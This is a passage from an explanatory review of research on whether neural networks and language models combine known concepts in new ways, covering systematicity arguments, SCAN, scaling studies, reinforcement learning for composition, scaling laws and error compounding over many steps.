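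These are failures of transfer from defining a concept to applying it, and the study does not show what was happening inside the models. Dreyfus and Dreyfus anticipated a possible defense, that when a network generalizes unexpectedly, one could equally well say it had been using a different definition of the category all along. On this view, a model may have a good concept that differs from ours. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by having models produce examples of a concept and then, separately, classify them. A model with its own consistent concept should classify its own examples as valid. Some models, including GPT-4o, often failed to do so, and for them the defense fails. Models that reason step by step before answering were much more consistent. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, and most of the newer ones reason this way, so the failure rates describe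 early 2025 better than late 2026. The method is still useful because it can show that a model lacks a stable concept even when nobody can agree on the correct one.

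## Whether networks combine known concepts in new ways

Premise 2 of the argument from composition requires compositional generalization, which means handling a combination correctly when the training data included each part but not the combination. Philosophers debated whether networks could do this long before anyone could test large ones, and their debate still shapes the experiments.

### Productivity and systematicity

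A system of thought is productive if it can represent an unlimited range of things, including ones it has never encountered. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives the example of the thought that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's, which readers have probably never considered but understand at once. A system is systematic if the ability to represent one thing brings the ability to represent related things. Anyone who can imagine a blue block on a red block can also imagine a red block on a blue one.

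In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned these properties into an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They relied mainly on systematicity, because nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, and a critic can therefore deny that people are truly productive. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody is able to think that John loves the girl but unable to think that the girl loves John.
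2. Only combinatorial structure explains this. The thought has separate parts for John, the girl and loving, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A mind that can build one arrangement has everything it needs to build the other.
3. A neural network either lacks representations with this structure, or has them because it implements a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program.
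4. Networks therefore either fail to explain systematicity or merely describe the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind without combinatorial structure to a traveler who has memorized a phrase book and may know one sentence but not its reverse. They accepted that someone could wire a network to be systematic. But they argued that someone could just as easily wire one to represent John loving the girl and not the girl loving John, so connectionism would not explain why human minds are never like that.

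Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain the human mind, but for AI their second possibility is not a problem. A network that learned to implement a symbol system would combine concepts in new ways, which is all that premise 2 requires. Symbolic AI also had systematicity from the start, since a program that can store "blue on red" can store "red on blue", and Cyc stalled for other reasons. Failing this test would badly damage the argument from composition, but passing it would show only that networks match symbolic AI in this respect.

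### Structure in a list of numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied by showing how a network's activity could hold a structured thought. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for the girl is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the structure. Smolensky's scheme gives each role a pattern too, for example (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the beloved, and multiplies every number in a person's pattern by every number in the role's:

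- John as lover is (1, 1, 2, 2), and the girl as beloved is (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents John loving the girl.
- The girl as lover is (3, 3, 1, 1), and John as beloved is (1, −1, 2, −2). Their sum, (4, 2, 3, −1), represents the girl loving John.

A later layer can find the lover by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 2) for John in the first case and (3, 1) for the girl in the second. The network can respond to who does what even though no single unit represents either person.

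Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John is no longer a genuine part of such a representation, and that nothing about networks makes them adopt this scheme. The first objection matters mostly to theories of the mind. The second also applies to AI, because Smolensky had shown that a network can express structured thoughts, but not that it would learn to do so.

Other critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but few readers can make sense of it. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards they would need to turn over to check a rule. Almost three quarters chose correctly when the rule was about beer and the drinking age, but hardly any did when a rule with the same logical form was about letters and numbers. If people are generally intelligent despite such lapses,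 a network could be too. This reply excuses only some failures, because these lapses occur when a task strains memory or requires unfamiliar abstract reasoning. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John", and a network would have to be at least that reliable.

In Skalse's version of the argument, networks could implement language-like representations in principle, but training may not find them. Skalse suspects that gradient descent favors representations in which similar things lie close together, and draws a comparison with vision. A fully connected network can express everything a convolutional network can, but it does not learn the same representations in practice because nothing in its training pushes it toward them. Skalse also allows that attention, which lets each word in current language models draw on earlier ones, may bring networks closer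 to reasoning with variables. Skalse finds the argument persuasive but its conclusion suspiciously strong. Whether training finds language-like representations can be tested by experiment, unlike the dispute over what counts as a genuine part.

### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran the best-known early test in 2018. Their SCAN task has 20,910 commands in simplified English, and a network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

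| What the test contained | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", which training included only alone | 90.3% |
| New combinations with "jump", which training included only alone | 1.2% |

A person who knows "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" does not need to practice "jump twice". The networks failed on commands like this, although they were almost perfect on the random test. They succeeded with "turn left" because the action for turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". They had therefore practiced combining that action with others, but had only produced JUMP by itself.

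More data and larger models did not fully solve the problem. *-CFQ* (2020), which tested the translation of questions into database queries, found compositional generalization difficult at every training size, though more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment on similar tasks, in which fine-tuning larger language models generally left results on new combinations flat or made them worse. Larger models did better when researchers put examples in the prompt instead, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. These results also count against assuming premise 3, since the effect of size depended on whether researchers used fine-tuning or prompting.

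In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a different kind of training could produce much more systematic behavior. They trained a small network on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own word meanings, so memorizing a word's meaning in one language didn't help in the next. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and recombine them. If "dax" means a red dot, "dax fep" means three red dots and "wif" means a green dot, then "wif fep" means three green dots.

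Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples followed by ten new phrases. People answered about 81% correctly and the network about 82%. The researchers had put some typical human mistakes into the network's training, so the close match is partly by design. But similar training also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%. The network got everything wrong on the test with longer commands and on several kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure. It had learned to recombine words in the ways it had practiced, but had not gained a general ability to build larger structures.

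### More pictures or more combinations

Two studies in 2025 tested whether scale would solve the problem and appeared to reach opposite conclusions. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties, such as the color and identity of a handwritten digit, then tested them on combinations that were not in the training data. In the simplest setting, each property had three values, and each value appeared in training with two of the other property's three values.

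The networks were nearly perfect on the pairs from training. On the remaining pairs, accuracy fell by 27 to 95%, although each dataset had at least one property for which it fell by only 3 to 17%. Digit recognition fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. A likely explanation is that color had become a misleading clue. If every red digit in training is a 0 or a 1, a network that treats redness as evidence against 2 will misread a red 2.

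Uselis and colleagues then gave networks up to four times as many pictures of the same pairs, and accuracy on new pairs still fell by 60 to 80%. In this test, each value, such as the color red, appeared with only one other value. If every red object is a ball and every blue object is a cube, a network can name the shape from the color alone without making a mistake in training, and more pictures of red balls would not correct this.

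Networks generalized better when each property had more values, even with the same number of pictures, and when training covered more of the possible pairs. Once it covered more than about three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most datasets. In those networks, the representation of a picture was close to a sum of one fixed pattern for each property. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network with exactly this structure can handle every pair after training that pairs each value with only two others. The trained networks needed far more than two pairings per value to develop this structure. CLIP and DINOv2, which had already trained on huge collections of images, had the structure only in part.

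In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks out of modules, each a set of weights for a small network. A task adds together the weights of a few modules, and a second network receives a description of the task and has to reproduce its outputs. With 32 modules and six per task, there are 906,192 possible combinations. Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance on combinations left out of training, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The researchers also proved that a network can cover all the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they did not prove that gradient descent will find such a network.

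The two studies conflict much less than their main results suggest. When Uselis and colleagues increased only the quantity of data, they added more pictures of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. Redhardt's networks also received a description of the parts, while Uselis's had to discover them in the pixels. Even Redhardt's networks did badly when the training tasks omitted a module or split the modules into groups that never mixed, and their performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare. A dataset in which every red object is a ball is an extreme case of groups that never mix.

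A less controlled robot experiment supports the same conclusion. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained robots on a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. As the vocabulary shrank from 17 words to 11, success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29%, while success on trained commands stayed high. But the smaller vocabulary also cut the number of training commands from 60 to 16, so the drop could reflect less variety, less training data, or both.

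Scaling data therefore supports premise 2 if it adds new combinations, which ordinary data does unevenly. Uselis and colleagues found that combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent in a collection of 400 million captioned images. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) gives the example of vision models that have trouble recognizing horses anywhere but on grass, because so many training photographs show horses in pastures.

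### One pass or many

The networks in these experiments had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A language model can also combine what it knows by writing those steps out. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a pass, a step can use an earlier result only if an earlier layer has computed it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. If the model writes a result down, the next pass can use it and continue from there.

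William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under some simplifying assumptions, transformers, the networks behind current language models, can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently if they write enough intermediate steps, but almost certainly cannot solve all of these problems without those steps.

Models can combine facts within a single pass, but not reliably. The two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin happened within one pass, using facts that had probably appeared many times in the model's training data. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of various sizes on questions that join two facts less often found together, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Even when a model could answer both halves separately, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models recalled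 more facts, but their failure rate on these questions was no lower. The rate fell when the model first wrote out and answered the intermediate question.

In 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues ran a stricter test by teaching models invented facts in separate documents. For example, one document named a person's spouse and another gave the city where that spouse was born. The models could name the spouse's birthplace if they wrote out the spouse's name first, but without writing the name first they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that the layers that look up the second fact come before the model has finished finding the first. After writing the name, the model can use all its layers again to look up the birthplace.

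In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that writing out the steps did not make language models reliable. They represented multi-step problems as graphs, with a node for each intermediate result, and tested models on increasingly large graphs. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, and two five-digit numbers 0% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on sizes it had trained on but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when its training data included every step of the working. Models were more often right when the training data contained similar fragments of calculation, so the researchers concluded that the models relied more on matching familiar fragments than on applying a general procedure. Early mistakes also caused errors in later steps,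 so a low final score does not mean that the models did every step badly.

### The Tower of Hanoi

By 2025, developers were training models to write long chains of reasoning before they answered. In June of that year Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested such models on puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free for temporary use. The solution is a neat case of composition:

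1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

The first and third steps are smaller versions of the whole puzzle, so *n* disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take seven moves and ten disks take 1,023.

Models that wrote out their reasoning did better than models that didn't on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were still within their length limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only a few in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training.

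Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke, but two of its criticisms were serious. First, the Apple test required models to list every move. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but the models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models received a zero for not solving them. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program to print the moves for 15 disks.

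The limit on output explains the failures with 15 disks, but not those with ten, whose moves would fit into about 10,000 tokens. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests. Models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. However, they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travelers when a solution existed, so the apparent collapse on that puzzle had come mainly from the test.

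Neither kind of answer is much evidence for premise 2, because neither requires much new combination. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, which it may have memorized, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. Listing the moves shows that it can carry out a known procedure over many steps without error, which many people would also find hard without physical disks. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a language model the procedure, used separate runs of the model for each move, and took a vote among the answers. This supports the view that accuracy over many steps had been the main obstacle, but it is not much evidence about whether a model could have found the procedure.

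### Rewarding right answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it to reason, using two further stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, which makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before, or only makes it more reliable at things it already did occasionally.

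Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations. They started with a model that knew a set of functions for transforming strings of characters, then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practiced and chains longer than any in its training. Training the model to imitate text using the same data did not have this effect. The ability also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

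How well a model combines functions depends heavily on what it practices. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task and tested models on unseen chains of four functions. After supervised training on chains of three, a model scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. When the researchers removed some functions from the reinforcement learning stage, practicing those functions in combination restored performance on longer chains, but practicing them individually did not.

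He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry when models had to insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Practicing single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them, whereas practicing sequences also maintained or improved performance on single operations. The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. A written solution has to put the branches one after another, so the model must look back for results it wrote much earlier. Models that had practiced only the individual steps performed those steps almost perfectly but scored nearly zero on larger branching tasks.

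*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives one reason training with rewards can work better than training by imitation. When models trained by imitation got a new combination wrong, they often produced a familiar one instead. Rewarding models only for the final answer weakened this bias.

Other studies found that reinforcement learning was not enough on its own. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that when a model's supervised examples included chains of two arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chains in the examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

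In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) reached a similar result with small programs that transform grids of colored squares. The model saw three grids before and after a transformation and had to write the program that produced the change. Its supervised training included 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs. Some two-step programs can be replaced by a single step. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it 180 degrees. Ma and Anand varied whether the two-step examples needed both steps and whether the grids ruled out a one-step answer. The table shows the percentage of new two-step tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

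| Training programs | Grids chosen to rule out one-step answers | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Need two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One step would do | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Counting the examples labeled "two-step" would have been misleading, because a model can satisfy examples with a shortcut without learning to combine anything. Reinforcement learning left the score at 1% or less when the starting model had seen only one-step programs. When the starting model had learned from genuine two-step programs, reinforcement learning improved the odds of success in a few attempts, but the advantage over the starting model disappeared when both had 512 attempts. Learning to combine two steps also transferred poorly to three-step tasks, of which the model solved only 2.2% after 250 two-step examples. The main experiments switched off written reasoning, but a version that started from worked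 steps gave much the same result.

Ma and Anand suggest that models did better in earlier studies because they had already met the relevant skills during pretraining, while the grid language was entirely new to them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues more generally that whether reinforcement learning can teach a combination depends on how well the model performs the parts and whether it ever produces a complete solution by chance. Ma and Anand used 2,500 tasks with 64 attempts at each, or 160,000 attempts in one round. A solution that the model would produce once in a million attempts would probably not come up, leaving nothing to reward. In experiments with small models, Qu found that reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every part, but that a modest number of worked examples of combinations made it effective.

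Premise 2 is therefore true of current networks, but it omits a condition. Networks can produce combinations that were absent from training, sometimes far from the examples, usually after some practice at combining parts of that kind. Language models get a lot of this practice from pretraining on a large share of everything people have written, which may be why they seem more flexible than networks trained on SCAN. For a kind of combination that hardly appears in text, somebody may have to supply the first examples.

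Reinforcement learning can also turn a combination of learned rules into a single new rule. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, so that they could check every step. One rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a". Together they reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers limited how much the network could write, so it could not solve the hardest problems one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. During reinforcement learning, it began to replace "bae" with "a" in one step, then reused such shortcuts on other problems, and eventually solved the hardest problems reliably within 16 attempts.

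Fine-tuning the network on its own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning, because some of those attempts had reached the right answer through invalid steps, and the network learned those steps too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that mostly lead to failure. Lenat's AM had stalled when its most productive method could no longer build on its own results. This network did not stall in that way, at least in a small domain with fixed rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model's shortcuts worked with new variables and on one pattern that training had never required.

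## How ability should grow when skills are combined

Premise 3 of the argument from composition is that networks get steadily better at combining concepts as they grow. The best-documented pattern, however, is that larger language models trained on more text make smaller prediction errors. Researchers have proposed two theories to link this drop in error to skills, but only one is about using skills together.

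### A formula for prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 2.3 if it was 10%. Researchers average this error over a large body of text that the model did not train on, and call the result the loss.

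In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to a model's size and data. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give it as

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is a floor that no model can get below, because people could have continued most texts in more than one way. The other two terms are the excess error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

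| Weights | Training tokens | Prediction error | Excess above 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.83 | 0.22 |

Each row has ten times the weights and ten times the data of the row above, and half the excess error. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so each row also takes about a hundred times as much. The constants hold only for one network design, one training procedure and one way of dividing text into tokens.

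The loss is an average, so it does not show which abilities a model has. Arora and Goyal use a well-known example by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has an error of 0.69 on that question, all of it excess. If one token in 10,000 depended on resolving a pronoun like this, mastering the skill would lower the loss by only 0.00007, and slightly better guesses about commas could lower it by as much.

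Developers have the same difficulty with their newest models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use the loss as a shared measure of progress. He expects important new abilities when the loss falls a little further, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Comparing companies is harder still because their models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, as *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains. If two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total error of 30, the one that divides it into 10 tokens has an error of 3 per token, while the one that divides it into 15 has an error of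 2.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the smooth fall in error as the sum of many small jumps. They make three assumptions:

1. What a model has to learn divides into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, and the model either has each one or lacks it.
2. Models learn the skills that are useful most often before the rarer ones.
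3. The frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*th most common skill is useful in proportion to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive number α.

A model that has learned the *n* most common skills still makes errors wherever it needs a rarer one. Its excess error is therefore proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies:

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

If α is 1, the frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The remaining sum is about 0.095 after 10 skills and 0.00995 after 100, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the excess error to about a tenth. If every skill uses the same number of weights, the number of skills grows in proportion to network size, and error falls as a power of that size. With the exponent of 0.34 from the formula above, halving this part of the error takes about eight times as many skills.

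The theory also predicts the exponent for data. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, rarer skills require larger datasets, and the exponent should be α/(α+1). For α = 0.34 this gives 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks. In each task, the network had to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, with extra input bits indicating which task to do. The tasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the first and third assumptions into the data.

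The evidence from language models was weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped together tokens that would lead gradient descent to adjust similar weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory implied that group sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08, and the measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The method is too rough for this result to strongly confirm the theory.

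Later work has supported parts of the theory and challenged others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law in frequency, which fits the third assumption if positions correspond to skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compared the theory with a "Domino" model, which predicts that error falls equally fast with training steps and with network size. Michaud's theory predicts a slower fall with training steps, and published results seem closer to the Domino model. Both models also predict that performance does not improve with network size at all if the *k*th skill is useful in proportion to 1/k, but researchers do observe improvement.

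Even if the theory is right, it gives premise 3 little direct support, because it describes a network that collects skills rather than combining them. Michaud and colleagues treat the skills as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. The theory also implies that a network learns a skill late if that skill rarely helps to predict text, however important it is, and this might be true of original research. Developers can change the order in which skills are learned by training on different material, but then the improvement no longer comes from size alone.

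### From single skills to groups

Arora and Goyal's theory is about using several skills on the same text. They assume that understanding a passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. Winograd's sentence, for example, requires grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal also assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a passage, and that errors on these questions closely track excess prediction error. They take the scaling law as given and do not try to explain how training produces skills.

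Since each passage draws its skills at random, a model's mistakes cannot all involve the same large group of skills. Suppose a model gets 10% of passages wrong and each passage takes eight skills. Even if the mistakes fall in the worst possible pattern, Arora and Goyal's formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 31% or lower. The argument then extends this guarantee to pairs of skills:

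1. Increase the weights and the data tenfold. This halves the excess error, so the model now gets 5% of passages wrong.
2. Join the passages two by two. At most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake.
3. Each joined passage uses 16 random skills, which one can also regard as eight random pairs.
4. This is the original situation with pairs in place of single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of about 31% or lower.

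Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for groups of four, and a further tenfold increase extends it to groups of eight. These are minimums, and a real model could do better.

In Arora and Goyal's example, 10,000 skills form about 2.5 × 10^27 groups of eight. No collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of these groups, so if models become competent at most of them, they cannot have memorized them all. The argument is weaker for smaller numbers. A set of 1,000 skills contains about 8.25 trillion groups of five. At 100 tokens per example, illustrating each group separately would take 825 trillion tokens, while Arora and Goyal put a large training set in 2023 at around 10 trillion. But a passage that uses eight skills illustrates 56 groups of five at once, so a large training set could include many of the groups.

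But the theory uses a weak notion of combination. In the proof, two unrelated paragraphs placed side by side count as one text that combines the skills of both. A model can understand both without using the result of one skill as the input to another, as it must when adding a column of digits or finding the capital of the state containing Dallas. The guarantee also covers only text like the training data and allows some skills and groups of skills to remain unlearned.

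In late 2023, Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, ran a more demanding test by asking models to write a few sentences on a given topic that illustrated several randomly chosen skills, such as a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that it must have produced combinations absent from its training data. Like the earlier experiments on unseen combinations, this supports the claim that models combine skills. It does not test whether the number of skills doubles with each tenfold increase in model size, which would require otherwise similar models of many sizes.

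### How errors compound

When each step depends on the one before, a single mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *k* steps with probability p^k. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

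k = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation to argue that language models were doomed, because the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while the length of tasks that models can finish grows rapidly.

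The formula assumes that one error ruins the task. But if a model notices 90% of its errors and redoes those steps correctly, its success rate per step effectively rises from 99% to about 99.9%. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people commonly expect the length of manageable tasks to grow faster than exponentially at some point for this reason, because a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months. Repeating each step and taking a vote can also help, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, but only if the attempts don't tend to go wrong in the same way. In Sinha and colleagues' own experiments, voting brought only marginal gains.

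Their main experiment removed the need for planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models in the same family went more turns before making a mistake, and the gains did not appear to shrink as size increased.

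The models failed sooner than they would have at a constant error rate, because they made errors more often as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the more new errors a model made. Very large models were still almost perfect after 100 turns when all the earlier answers were correct, but they too made more errors when many of those answers were wrong. The likely reason is that these networks are trained to continue text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a run of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

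Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the record contained. Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Even models with hundreds of billions of weights could not reliably add more than six without reasoning first. When models did reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied exactly, these lengths would correspond to per-step success rates of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%.

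Developers have since replaced these models, and the task is far simpler than real work, where a model has to choose its steps and can often reach the goal in several ways. Still, the experiment gives premise 3 some of its best direct support, since larger models of the same family carried out longer chains of dependent steps. Making models larger did not stop earlier errors from leading to more errors, but a different kind of training did.

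### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

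Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 95% accuracy per digit the score is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough in the overall score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves for arithmetic became much smoother.

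An all-or-nothing score can matter more to a user than partial credit, because a program with one wrong character may not run at all. Measuring the steps beforehand may make a sudden rise in that score predictable.

Some jumps do not depend on the scoring rule. The networks that learned 500 parity tasks were scored on a continuous measure of error, and each task still went abruptly from unlearned to learned. Michaud and colleagues also measured how well language models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. The error on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, though for most tokens it fell over several sizes. In their theory, performance on a task improves suddenly if the task depends on one skill or on several of similar frequency, and gradually if its skills differ widely in frequency. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to chance.

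How large an improvement looks also depends on the measure used. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees of temperature do. The same new model can be a large improvement on one test and a small one on another, and neither description is more correct. "Regularly" in premise 3 can therefore describe growth on a particular measure, such as the number of steps completed, but not growth in ability as such.

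### What is being scaled

The scaling law describes what happens when size and data grow but the method stays the same, and developers have changed the method. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

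Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year, so matching a model from two years ago takes one thirty-sixth as much. The paper placed many models on a common scale of ability and attributed to better software the improvement that differences in training computation didn't explain. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, they will have underestimated algorithmic progress.

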